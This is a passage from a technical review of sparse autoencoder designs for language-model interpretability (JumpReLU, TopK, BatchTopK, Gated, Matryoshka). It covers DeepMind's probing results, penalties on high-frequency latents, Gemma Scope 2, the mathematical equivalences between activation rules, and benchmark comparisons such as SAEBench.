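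| Drop compared with a probe on the original activations | Training | Test | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope SAE | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| SAE trained further on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The loss was negligible on familiar prompts but much larger on unfamiliar ones. An SAE can therefore preserve enough information to solve a task on familiar data but lose some of what makes the solution generalise. This would be hard to notice from the reconstruction error, which averages over everything in the activation.

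SAEs did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the test data. In an early version of the test, a strong latent responded to question marks, which led the team to notice that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before the final comparison. Removing them also helped the linear probes, which would probably have learned the same shortcuts, so the comparison somewhat understates the value of the SAEs.

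Even this advantage may not be specific to SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simpler methods could identify accidental correlations about as well. In a companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they reported that SAE probes did not consistently beat the alternatives under difficult conditions. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both this study and DeepMind's, so the two are not fully independent. Anthropic researchers had found that SAE probes were slightly better at detecting biological misuse, where the relevant information was probably spread over more of the prompt.

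Smith and colleagues did not consider their own test decisive. They changed course because other groups had reported disappointing results when using SAEs to remove knowledge from models and to steer them, and because clear successes were rare. They still considered SAEs useful for exploring unexpected behaviour, but thought the field had invested too much in them. They advised spending less time on improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction and more on understanding why SAEs fail at practical tasks.

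A later result supports that advice. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, although they explained about 71% of the variance.

All the SAEs in DeepMind's probing test used JumpReLU, so the result can't show whether another activation rule would have done better. The team did not respond by looking for a better rule. They had spent the previous year improving their SAEs' scores on the measurements labs used to compare designs, and now doubted that further gains on them would matter much.

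### Replies to the negative results

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that the probing test did not measure what the team said it did. He expected that even a perfect SAE, with an understandable latent for everything in the activation, might not produce better sparse probes. He thought the test measured whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, and they may not, however well an SAE finds those concepts. He thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the latents, for example by blocking those that reflect a known accidental correlation.

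Nanda, who leads DeepMind's team, replied that this was only one of many results that had changed his mind. He would have accepted SAE probes that came close to the linear ones. The size of the gap suggested to him that the SAEs had not found the right concepts, either because the SAEs were poor or because harmful intent is not a single concept in the model. Arthur Conmy, also on the team, said he had become more sceptical of interpretability research in general and still thought SAEs were underperforming relative to the effort spent on them.

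Tom McGrath defended SAEs on different grounds, arguing that a linear probe can find only what its labels describe, while unsupervised methods such as SAEs can reveal something nobody thought to look for. Nanda agreed that this remained promising. The probing test could not measure this ability because the team chose the concept in advance.

A commenter raised the related problem that the model may have its own concept that overlaps almost completely with harmful intent but differs from the benchmark's definition in a few cases. An SAE that correctly found the model's concept would then score worse than a probe trained on the benchmark's labels. Predicting the model's own behaviour, such as whether it will refuse, would better test whether the SAE had found the concept the model uses. This is a good objection to treating the result as proof that SAEs find the wrong features, but it answers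 the practical complaint less well, since a safety team that needs to detect harmful prompts would still choose the linear probe.

### Latents that fire too often

The March 2025 update also modifies JumpReLU to address high-frequency latents. In the July 2024 paper, both JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did. These latents made up at most 0.06% of a dictionary of 131,072, or about 79 latents, but they tended to be harder to interpret.

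Smith and colleagues traced the problem to the L0 penalty. If $\omega_i$ is the share of tokens on which latent $i$ fires, the average penalty is

$$\lambda \sum_i \omega_i$$

Only the sum matters. One latent that fires on half of all tokens costs the same as 50 latents that each fire on 1%. If the frequent latent reduces the reconstruction error more, training will favour it. The team therefore added a term that grows with the square of the frequency:

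$$\lambda \sum_i \omega_i\left(1 + \frac{\omega_i}{\omega_0}\right)$$

The constant $\omega_0$ is the frequency at which the extra term equals the original one. With $\omega_0 = 0.1$, the 50 rare latents together add 50 × 0.01 × 1.1 = 0.55 times $\lambda$ to the penalty, while the frequent one adds 0.5 × 6 = 3 times $\lambda$. The team could train with this penalty using the same substitute gradient as before, because a latent's frequency is its average on-off value over a batch.

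In SAEs with 131,072 latents, the new penalty largely removed the high-frequency latents and only slightly increased reconstruction error at a given L0. With $\omega_0 = 0.1$, it left the frequencies of the other latents almost unchanged.

To test whether this made the SAEs more interpretable, the team weighted each latent's interpretability score by how often the latent fired. Studies usually score a random sample of latents and weight them equally. An SAE could do well on that measure if most of its latents responded to particular pairs of words, even if a few unintelligible latents fired constantly and contributed most of the reconstruction. With scores weighted by frequency, the new penalty usually improved on standard JumpReLU, although Gated SAEs seemed best when few latents were active.

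The team was unsure whether removing these latents was right. Some may represent real properties of the text that people do not yet understand. The penalty might also split one unintelligible latent into several rarer ones that are no clearer. A commenter suggested that frequent latents could be the axes of a space that the model uses on most tokens. If so, splitting them would improve the scores but make the SAE represent the model less accurately.

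DeepMind's SAEs had thresholds and a penalty very similar to Anthropic's tanh penalty, yet some high-frequency latents remained. The added thresholds had seemed the most likely reason Anthropic returned to that penalty, but it now seems more likely that they reduced the problem without removing it, and that the team accepted the rest.

### Gemma Scope 2

DeepMind kept training SAEs after lowering the priority of research on them. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a second collection, released in December 2025, which covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The collection also includes transcoders, which predict the output of a layer's neurons from their input, and models that connect several layers. The team hoped these would help researchers trace behaviour such as jailbreaks and misleading written reasoning through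 a whole model.

The SAEs still use JumpReLU, but the designers now choose the L0 directly. The July 2024 paper had already tested a penalty of this kind,

$$\lambda \left(\frac{\|f\|_0}{L^*} - 1\right)^2$$

where $L^*$ is the target number of active latents. With $\lambda = 1$ throughout, the SAEs ended close to their various targets. Gemma Scope 2 uses a rescaled version:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, \frac{2}{L^*} \big(\|f\|_0 - L^*\big)^2$$

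The stated purpose of the factor $2/L^*$ is to make the penalty's gradient roughly match that of the older linear penalty when the number of active latents is twice the target. But the formula as given has a slope of $4\lambda(\|f\|_0 - L^*)/L^*$, which is $4\lambda$ at twice the target, while the linear penalty's slope is $\lambda$. A factor of $1/(2L^*)$ would make the slopes equal there. The mismatch matters mainly to someone who reuses a value of $\lambda$ from the first Gemma Scope, since the slope at twice the target would be four times what they expected.

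If the training code applies the formula to each token separately, the loss would also favour the same number of active latents on every token, as TopK does. That would weaken one of the reasons DeepMind had given for choosing JumpReLU. Suppose the target is 100, and half the tokens have 50 active latents while the other half have 150. The average is on target, but every token incurs a penalty of $50\lambda$. Applying the penalty to the average over a batch instead would avoid this. The paper describes the target as an expected sparsity, which fits a batch average better, but the formula doesn't include an average.

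A separate penalty on frequent latents, adapted from the March 2025 work, eliminated all latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens. In one of the Gemma 3 models, the more frequent latents again scored slightly lower on automated tests of interpretability. The paper doesn't resolve the earlier doubt about whether the penalty removes unintelligible latents or merely splits them.

The team also used Matryoshka training, named after Russian nesting dolls. It asks several nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own. In its usual form, the reconstruction loss is

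$$\sum_{m} \|x - \hat{x}_{1:m}\|_2^2$$

where $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ uses only the first $m$ latents. For example, the values of $m$ could be 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000. The first 1,000 latents then contribute to all three reconstructions, so training favours putting the most widely useful features there.

Matryoshka SAEs address a fault called feature absorption. Suppose one latent represents words that begin with S and another represents the word "snake". An ordinary SAE can use one fewer active latent by letting the "snake" latent also carry the information about the first letter. The S latent then stays off for "snake", and anyone using it to find words that begin with S will miss that word. In a Matryoshka SAE, the smallest part of the dictionary may have no latent for "snake", so it needs the S latent to fire to reconstruct the word well. Smith and colleagues had called Matryoshka SAEs a recent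 reason for optimism, because a fairly small change to the loss seemed to reduce absorption considerably.

In Gemma Scope 2, latents near the start of the dictionary fired more often than later ones, though not in strict order. The frequency penalty counteracts this tendency among the most active latents, because it discourages any latent from firing on a large share of tokens. McDougall and colleagues do not report how the two changes affect each other.

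The probing experiment also led to some other changes. For the chat models, the team took SAEs trained on ordinary text and trained them further on the models' own responses to users. They also gave a few SAEs a short final round of training to preserve the language model's predictions as well as its activations. For the models that span several layers, they typically trained with BatchTopK and then converted the result to JumpReLU. They chose BatchTopK more because a known number of active latents makes efficient use of Google's processors than because of any idea about features.

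McDougall and colleagues say they are now less excited about fundamental research into new SAE architectures. The first Gemma Scope paper ended with a list of open problems that included improving SAEs. A similar list in the second paper omits that category and instead includes uses such as explaining strange model behaviour, and comparisons with simpler methods. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on 1 December 2025, Nanda (2025) described a similar but broader change. He said his team no longer aimed at a complete understanding of models and chose work that it could test on current models and connect to specific safety goals.

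## Are the activation rules one design under several names

After training, the later designs all turn pre-activations into latents in the same way. If $z_i$ is the pre-activation of latent $i$ and $\tau$ is a threshold, then

$$f_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The designs differ in what the threshold depends on. JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold, which stays the same on every token. TopK in effect uses a single threshold that applies to all latents and changes from token to token. BatchTopK, a variant from 2024, keeps the largest pre-activations in a batch of tokens, so its threshold changes only from batch to batch. Gao and colleagues list ProLU and TRec as other names for the JumpReLU function.

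A small example with two tokens and four latents makes the differences visible:

| Pre-activations | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Token B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Suppose that the decoder directions are perpendicular and of length one, and that each pre-activation equals the true strength of its feature. Leaving out a latent then adds the square of its pre-activation to the reconstruction error. Each of the following rules keeps four values in total, an average of two per token:

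| Rule | Active on A | Active on B | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, $k = 2$ | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 0.95 |
| BatchTopK, average of 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 0.30 |
| JumpReLU, every threshold 0.5 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 0.30 |
| JumpReLU, thresholds 1.0, 0.35, 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 0.78 |

BatchTopK and JumpReLU with a shared threshold give identical results. When each latent has its own threshold, JumpReLU keeps the same number of latents on each token but a different latent on token B.

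### A Gated encoder is a JumpReLU encoder

In DeepMind's Gated SAE, the gate and magnitude pre-activations share their weights, so each is a stretched and shifted copy of the other:

$$\pi^{\text{mag}}_i = e^{r_i}\big(\pi^{\text{gate}}_i - b^{\text{gate}}_i\big) + b^{\text{mag}}_i$$

The gate opens when $\pi^{\text{gate}}_i$ is above zero. Substituting zero into the formula shows that this happens exactly when $\pi^{\text{mag}}_i$ is above

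$$\theta_i = b^{\text{mag}}_i - e^{r_i}\, b^{\text{gate}}_i$$

This is a JumpReLU latent with threshold $\theta_i$, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues showed in the Gated paper, three months before they published the JumpReLU design. The conversion also works in reverse. To turn a JumpReLU latent into a gated one, set $r_i = 0$ and make the gate's bias smaller than the magnitude's by the threshold. (If $\theta_i$ comes out negative, the gate never blocks a positive value and the latent is an ordinary ReLU.)

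In the example, a gate bias 0.5 below the magnitude bias gives gate values of 2.5, 0.7, 0.4 and −0.3 on token A, and 0.3, −0.1, −0.2 and −0.4 on token B. Three gates open on A and one on B, as with a JumpReLU threshold of 0.5.

The two designs still train differently. A Gated SAE's L1 penalty adds up the positive gate values, which come to 3.6 on A and 0.3 on B, so the penalty is twelve times as large on A. A JumpReLU SAE's penalty counts active latents, and there are three on A and one on B, so the penalty is only three times as large on A.

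The 2023 designs differ from this family because a ReLU measures a feature's strength from the same number it uses as the cut-off. The Gated paper illustrates the problem with a toy example. When a feature is absent, its pre-activation varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and when it is present, around 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A ReLU that starts at 0 fires on half the tokens without the feature. One that starts at 1 fires on only 16% of them, but it outputs 1 when the true value is 2. Doubling the output corrects that value but distorts others, since 3 becomes 4 and 1.5 becomes 1. All the later rules avoid this problem, so the main mathematical difference is between the 2023 designs and all the later ones.

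### Thresholds that move

With $k = 2$, TopK acts like a threshold between 0.9 and 1.2 on token A and between 0.3 and 0.4 on token B, so no fixed threshold shared by all latents could match TopK on both tokens.

Separate JumpReLU thresholds of 0.5, 0.35, 1.0 and 0.5 would reproduce TopK's choices on these two tokens, but not on every input. If latents 3 and 4 rose to 0.9 and 0.85 on token B, TopK would switch off latents 1 and 2, even though their own pre-activations had not changed. JumpReLU would leave them on, because it compares each latent only with its own threshold. TopK and JumpReLU are therefore different functions, whatever thresholds are chosen.

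To be active, a latent must reduce the error by at least the square of the threshold. For TopK, this required reduction is at least 0.81 on token A and at most 0.16 on token B, so it is at least five times as large on A. This difference makes sense only if there is a reason to give both tokens the same number of latents, and OpenAI's team did not offer one.

How much this matters in a trained SAE depends on the training. Gao and colleagues took SAEs trained with TopK and ran them with a fixed threshold instead. The error was the same as with TopK at average L0s below the training value of $k$, but the fixed threshold did worse above it. This gap nearly vanished in SAEs trained with Multi-TopK, which also reconstructs with a larger number of latents, and was absent in those trained with ReLU. An exact count does not seem to be essential. For the comparisons in *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan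 and colleagues used a faster, approximate algorithm to find the $k$ largest values, and the results were similar.

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, removed TopK's fixed number of active latents per token. Their rule keeps the $n \times k$ largest pre-activations across a batch of $n$ tokens. The rest of the design is OpenAI's, including the AuxK loss against dead latents. In one of their SAEs for GPT-2 small, some tokens had a single active latent and others more than 80. The tokens with very few included the marker at the start of each text, where the language model has not yet read anything but TopK would still keep $k$ latents active.

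BatchTopK's threshold varies less between batches as the batch size grows. With 4,096 tokens per batch, 12,288 latents and $k = 32$, it keeps the top 131,072 of about 50 million pre-activations, or 0.26%. The pre-activation value at that cut-off is nearly the same in every large, well-mixed batch, so during training BatchTopK behaves almost like a shared fixed threshold.

After training, Bussmann and colleagues make the threshold fully fixed. They record the smallest surviving activation in each of several batches and use the average:

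$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_X\big[\min\{z_{i,j}(X) \mid z_{i,j}(X) > 0\}\big]$$

Here $z_{i,j}(X)$ is the activation of latent $j$ on token $i$ of batch $X$, after BatchTopK has set the activations it doesn't keep to zero. From then on the SAE is a JumpReLU SAE with one threshold for all latents. This also stops the latents active on one token from depending on the other tokens in the batch.

Replacing BatchTopK with a fixed threshold gives close but not identical results. If a batch contained two copies of token A, BatchTopK with $k = 2$ would keep four values, while a threshold of 0.5 would keep six. A long technical document might also have more than $k$ values per token above the threshold. The fixed threshold preserves the average L0 only over text that resembles the training data.

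Researchers now routinely convert BatchTopK SAEs to JumpReLU SAEs after training. DeepMind did so for some of the models in Gemma Scope 2, and *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains its SAEs with BatchTopK and then runs them with a threshold estimated from training. In the encoder of a converted SAE, the only sign that it wasn't trained as a JumpReLU SAE is that all its thresholds are equal.

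### One threshold or many

Even that clue depends on the decoder, because the scaling loophole described in the first section can turn separate thresholds into a shared one. Dividing each latent's encoder weights and bias by its threshold, and multiplying its decoder direction by the same number, changes every threshold to 1 and leaves each latent's contribution the same.

With the thresholds 1.0, 0.35, 0.5 and 0.5, the pre-activations become:

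| Rescaled pre-activations | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 3.0 | 3.43 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Token B | 0.8 | 1.14 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

A shared threshold of 1 now keeps latents 1, 2 and 3 on A and latent 2 on B. BatchTopK keeps the same four, because they are the largest values. A single threshold can therefore do everything that separate thresholds can when the SAE's decoder lengths are free, as in Anthropic's recipes since April 2024. OpenAI and DeepMind fix the lengths at one, which rules out the conversion.

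BatchTopK would still not learn the right thresholds if the lengths were free. Rescaling a latent in this way changes the reconstruction only if it changes which latents are active, and ordinary gradients don't include the effect of that change. The reconstruction error therefore provides no direct signal for how BatchTopK should scale one latent relative to another. JumpReLU gets this signal from its substitute gradient.

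The signal is useful if some latents are less reliable than others. In the idealised example, separate thresholds only increased the error, because every pre-activation was correct. Suppose instead that when latent 1 has a pre-activation of $z$, its feature is present at strength $z$ with probability $p$ and otherwise absent. Switching the latent on reduces the error by $z^2$ if the feature is present and increases it by $z^2$ if not, for an average gain of $(2p - 1)z^2$. If the penalty for each active latent is 0.25, the gain exceeds it when $z$ is above 0.5 for a latent that is always right, but only when $z$ is above 1.0 for one that is right 62.5% of the time. Separate thresholds can allow for this difference without changing the scale of the activations.

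### One step of an older algorithm

Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, derive ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK from a single problem. Given a fixed dictionary $D$, whose columns are the decoder directions, sparse coding looks for the latents that minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|x - (Df + b)\|_2^2 + \lambda R(f)$$

where $R$ is a penalty that favours sparse solutions. A standard way to solve this, the proximal gradient method, repeats two moves. The first changes the latents in the direction that reduces the reconstruction error and gives a list of values $u$. The second replaces $u$ with the list $v$ that minimises

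$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|v - u\|_2^2 + \lambda R(v)$$

so it stays close to $u$ while lowering the penalty.

If the method starts with every latent at zero and takes a step of size one, the first move gives $u = D^\top(x - b)$. This is an encoder's pre-activation, with the decoder directions as its weights. The second move then plays the part of the activation function, and the choice of penalty determines which one it is. All three penalties below also forbid negative latents:

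| Penalty | Effect of the second move | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, $\lambda = 0.5$ | Subtract $\lambda$, set negatives to zero (ReLU) | 2.5, 0.7, 0.4, 0 | 0.3, 0, 0, 0 |
| L0, $\lambda = 0.125$ | Keep values of at least $\sqrt{2\lambda} = 0.5$ (JumpReLU) | 3.0, 1.2, 0.9, 0 | 0.8, 0, 0, 0 |
| No cost up to 2 active latents, more forbidden | Keep the two largest (TopK) | 3.0, 1.2, 0, 0 | 0.8, 0.4, 0, 0 |

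With an L0 penalty, keeping a value $u$ adds $\lambda$ to the loss and dropping it adds $\tfrac{1}{2}u^2$, so the two are equal at $u = \sqrt{2\lambda}$. With L1, the same latents survive, but each is 0.5 too small. The later designs were meant to remove this shrinkage.

This proves that each activation function exactly solves a small optimisation problem, and that the three problems differ only in the penalty. An SAE's encoder may still not solve the sparse-coding problem. Its single step is enough if all the decoder directions are perpendicular, but they cannot all be perpendicular when the dictionary has more directions than dimensions.

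Suppose two directions of length one have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and the input is the first direction at strength 3. The first step, which is the only one an SAE performs, gives latents of 3.0 and 1.5. A threshold of 0.5 keeps both, although the second feature is absent. A second step would give 2.25 and 0, and a third would give the correct values, 3.0 and 0.

Zhu and colleagues make up for this by letting the encoder learn its own weights, as real SAEs do, instead of copying the decoder's. In the two-direction case, a detector for the second latent that is perpendicular to the first direction would immediately give 0. But then the encoder no longer carries out a step of the original algorithm for that dictionary. In practice, the encoder's weights can differ greatly from the decoder's, as Nanda's replication of Anthropic's 2023 SAE showed.

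The derivation also gives every latent the same threshold. To produce thresholds of 1.0, 0.35, 0.5 and 0.5, $\lambda$ would have to vary across latents, with values of 0.5, 0.061, 0.125 and 0.125. DeepMind's loss has a single $\lambda$, and its thresholds differ because training adjusts them to the data. The derivation takes the dictionary as given, so it doesn't show whether training with each of the three rules would produce the same dictionary.

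Zhu and colleagues focused mainly on the fact that none of the three rules allows negative latents, so an SAE needs two latents for a pair of opposites such as male and female. Their own rule, AbsTopK, keeps the $k$ values furthest from zero in either direction, and in one of their SAEs a single latent was positive for "man" and negative for "woman". On four language models, AbsTopK scored higher than TopK and JumpReLU on most tasks. This is a real disagreement about features, but it doesn't separate Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, whose rules all exclude negative latents.

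### Different ways to count

The sparsity terms in the later designs have also moved close together. Suppose latents 1, 2 and 3 are active on token A and latent 1 on token B, as with a shared threshold of 0.5. Before multiplying by $\lambda$, the penalties are:

| Sparsity term | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| L1 (2023 designs) | 5.1 | 0.8 |
| L0 (DeepMind, July 2024) | 3 | 1 |
| Tanh with $c = 4$ (Anthropic, January 2025) | 2.998 | 0.997 |
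| Squared distance from a target L0 of 2 (DeepMind) | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The tanh penalty agrees with the L0 count to within 0.4% on both tokens.

TopK and BatchTopK limit the number of active latents instead of adding a sparsity term to the loss, but a limit and a penalty can select the same latents. In the example, any penalty per latent between 0.16 and 0.64 selects the same latents as BatchTopK's limit of four. With a penalty, however, designers have to search for the value that gives the L0 they want. Bussmann and colleagues used penalties of 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 to get JumpReLU SAEs for GPT-2 small with L0s near 16, 32 and 64.

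The target-L0 penalty lies in between, because the penalty for an extra latent adjusts until the number of active latents reaches the target. The table applies the *Jumping Ahead* formula to each token separately, which favours the same number of active latents on every token. Gemma Scope 2 applies its version to the batch average, which doesn't favour equal numbers. The same loss can therefore imitate TopK when applied per token, or BatchTopK when applied to a batch average.

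### Why training can still separate them

The argument against treating these designs as one is that they are trained differently. ProLU is the same function as JumpReLU but uses a different substitute gradient for the threshold. Gao and colleagues found that ProLU reconstructed activations less well than TopK or Gated SAEs at the same L0, whereas DeepMind's JumpReLU matched or beat both. The experiments used different language models, so they do not isolate the effect of the gradient, but the function alone evidently does not determine the result. DeepMind's earlier experiment, which gave a frozen ReLU SAE the architecture of a Gated one, also suggests this.

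DeepMind and Anthropic also train the same JumpReLU function differently. Only Anthropic uses the sparsity penalty to train the encoder and decoder, so training its SAEs can change a latent's direction to make the latent fire less often.

Anthropic and DeepMind also apply the substitute gradient over windows of different widths. For a model with 4,096 entries per activation, DeepMind's window would be 0.064 wide on Anthropic's scale. Anthropic's is 2 wide, about 31 times as wide. With a threshold of 0.5, seven of the example's eight pre-activations would fall inside Anthropic's window and none inside DeepMind's.

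The number of active latents (L0) can change what an SAE learns, even when the activation rule stays the same. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained BatchTopK SAEs on artificial data made from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. With an L0 of 11, the SAE recovered the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, its latents mixed features that tended to occur together. Training favored these mixed latents because their error (2.73) was lower than that of the true features at the same L0 (4.88). Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report the same conclusions for JumpReLU SAEs.

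This is a reason to think the difference between fixed and variable budgets matters. If tokens contain different numbers of features, a fixed $k$ is too low for some of them even when it is right on average, and TopK might then mix features that BatchTopK would keep apart. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiment makes this plausible but doesn't test it, because they varied the average L0 rather than the count on individual tokens. Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK reconstructs better than TopK at the same average L0, but this is weak evidence that BatchTopK mixes features less, since mixing features can also lower reconstruction error.

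The features an SAE learns also depend on how L0 changes during training. In another experiment on the same kind of data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the L0 gradually over the first 25,000 training steps and then held it at 11 for 5,000 more. An SAE that started at an L0 of 20 learned the correct features, while one that started at 2, with the same activation rule and final L0, still had many wrong features at the end. If real activations behave like the artificial ones, Anthropic's January 2025 recipe, which also lowers L0 from a high starting value, offers some protection against early mistakes. OpenAI could get the same protection by lowering $k$ during training, as Makhzani and Frey did.

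## Which design wins in direct comparisons

TopK, Gated and JumpReLU SAEs have beaten the 2023 combination of ReLU and an L1 penalty in nearly every direct comparison. The ranking among the newer designs is much less clear, and the labs' tests tend to favour their own designs.

The table covers the labs' comparisons and three from elsewhere. The 2024 post *SAEs discover meaningful features in the IOI task* describes how well latents can steer a language model. SAEBench (Karvonen and colleagues) scores SAEs on both practical tasks and reconstruction. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used artificial activations, so they knew the true features.

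| Run by | Activations from | Designs | Main measure | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues, DeepMind, April 2024 | Three models, up to Gemma-7B | ReLU, Gated | Loss recovered | Gated, DeepMind's own |
| Gao and colleagues, OpenAI, June 2024 | GPT-2 small and GPT-4 | ReLU, ProLU, Gated, TopK | Reconstruction error | TopK, OpenAI's own, about level with Gated |
| *SAEs discover meaningful features in the IOI task*, June 2024 | GPT-2 small | ReLU, Gated, TopK | Success at steering | TopK, in most cases |
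| Rajamanoharan and colleagues, DeepMind, July 2024 | Gemma 2 9B | Gated, TopK, JumpReLU | Rise in the language model's loss | JumpReLU, DeepMind's own, sometimes level with TopK |
| Anthropic, August 2024 | An unnamed medium-sized model | L1 and newer variants | Whether Claude can predict when latents fire | The newer variants, about level with each other |
| Karvonen and colleagues, March 2025 | Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M | Seven | Eight measures | BatchTopK on reconstruction, Matryoshka on five other measures |
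| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026 | Artificial data | Five | Match with the true features | Matryoshka |

### The labs' own tests

At 32,768 latents and the same L0, OpenAI's TopK SAEs had lower reconstruction error than ReLU and ProLU SAEs, and about the same error as Gated SAEs. TopK's advantage over ReLU grew with the number of latents. On GPT-2 small with 131,072 latents, TopK also degraded the language model's predictions the least, even when reconstruction error was equal. TopK's errors therefore seem to fall more often on parts of the activation that the model hardly uses.

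Gao and colleagues also found TopK latents easier than ReLU latents to describe with token patterns. Recall, the share of a latent's activations that the descriptions matched, was more than 1.5 times as high for TopK latents, while precision was less than 10% lower.

Changing the activation function after training is an easy way to remove part of ReLU's disadvantage. The OpenAI team sometimes got a better trade-off by training a ReLU SAE with a weak penalty and then switching to TopK or a fixed threshold than by training it with a penalty strong enough to reach the same L0.

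A month later, DeepMind's team compared JumpReLU with TopK and Gated SAEs, leaving out ProLU because of OpenAI's result. They trained SAEs with 131,072 latents on the residual stream, the attention output and the neuron output at three layers of Gemma 2 9B. They trained each SAE on 8 billion tokens, by which point training had levelled off. They then inserted each SAE into the language model and measured how much the prediction loss rose on 2,048 passages of 1,024 tokens.

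At the same L0, JumpReLU consistently did better than Gated and was at least as good as TopK, often slightly better. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call JumpReLU a mild improvement over earlier methods, partly because it takes less compute to train.

JumpReLU SAEs have more high-frequency latents than Gated SAEs, which may explain some of their lead. DeepMind's team thought that penalizing these latents might bring JumpReLU's results closer to Gated's, and that Gated SAEs could already be close to the best possible without high-frequency latents. This now seems less likely, because reconstruction got only slightly worse when DeepMind later tested a frequency penalty.

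DeepMind also checked whether better reconstruction had made the latents harder to understand. Five people each rated one latent from each of 81 SAEs, without knowing which design it came from, by answering "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether it mostly represented a single concept. The three designs received similar answers, but each had only 135 ratings. If about half the latents in each design were clear, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 12 percentage points between two designs, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

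For a larger sample, the team had Gemini Flash, a Google language model, describe 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs and then predict their activations from the descriptions. The average correlation between predicted and real activations was slightly higher for JumpReLU SAEs than for Gated ones, but it varied far more between latents within each design. Gemini Flash made its predictions on the same texts it had used to write the descriptions, so a high correlation doesn't show that a description would work on new text.

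Anthropic's August 2024 comparison started from a doubt about this whole line of work. The team wondered whether the newer designs achieved a better L0 only because they optimised L0 more directly than L1 did, without any gain in interpretability. To find out, they trained six kinds of SAE, with about 260,000 latents and 400 million tokens each, and gave Claude 3 Haiku two tasks:

- In the contrastive test, Claude saw two sentences that differed in one concept, along with texts that activate a latent. It had to guess which of the two sentences activated the latent.
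- In the sort test, it saw examples for two latents and one further text, and had to guess which latent the text would activate more strongly.

All the newer variants beat the standard L1 SAE, but their scores were so close that the team advised against drawing conclusions from the differences. The team suggested that ease of use, reliability at larger scale and convenience for tracing a model's computations might matter more.

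The team had chosen these measures because, on L1 SAEs, scores improved as the training loss fell. The measures are therefore suitable for detecting the kind of improvement the team already knew about, but they might miss others. Still, Anthropic's established L1 design came last in Anthropic's own test, on measures chosen using that design, so favouritism can't explain the result.

The same update helps explain why Anthropic returned to the tanh penalty. By August 2024, tanh no longer produced an unusual number of high-frequency latents, and those that remained were about as interpretable as those in other designs. The team guessed that the April 2024 changes to its training recipe had fixed the problem, but hadn't tested this. So the thresholds Anthropic added in January 2025 probably weren't what made tanh usable.

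### SAEBench and practical tasks

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs on the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. The seven designs were ReLU (with Anthropic's April 2024 recipe as the reference), TopK, Gated, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, a Matryoshka version of BatchTopK, and p-annealing, which gradually turns the L1 penalty into something closer to a count of active latents. Dictionaries had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and L0 ranged from 20 to 1,000. They trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens in the same order.

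The benchmark has eight measures. The last column gives the results for the largest dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B, mainly at L0s between 40 and 200:

| Measure | What the researchers test | Matryoshka best? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the language model predicts text with the SAE spliced in | No |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can tell from a description which texts activate a latent | No |
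| Sparse probing | Whether a few latents are enough to classify texts, for example by language or profession | Yes |
| Absorption | How often a general latent fails to fire because a more specific one has taken over its role | Yes |
| RAVEL | Whether editing latents can move Paris to Japan, in the model's answers, while its people still speak French | Yes |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether switching off gender latents stops a biased classifier from using gender to guess a profession | Yes |
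| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether switching off one class's latents harms only the classifier for that class | Yes |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes dangerous biology knowledge and leaves other knowledge intact | No |

BatchTopK had the highest loss recovered at L0s below 100, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU. At L0s between 100 and 500, the first five were nearly level. Matryoshka ranked fifth on loss recovered, the measure that had guided most SAE research, but it led on five other measures, with a lead of 30–40% on absorption and spurious correlation removal.

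The ranking of other designs also depended on the measure. Gated beat p-annealing on loss recovered but did worse on absorption. ReLU was worst on loss recovered and behind every other design on four of the practical measures. But among SAEs with the largest dictionaries, ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 were the best at classifying texts with a single latent.

OpenAI's and DeepMind's designs differ most in their activation rules, but the largest differences on SAEBench's practical tasks came from Matryoshka training, which works with different activation rules, including JumpReLU in Gemma Scope 2.

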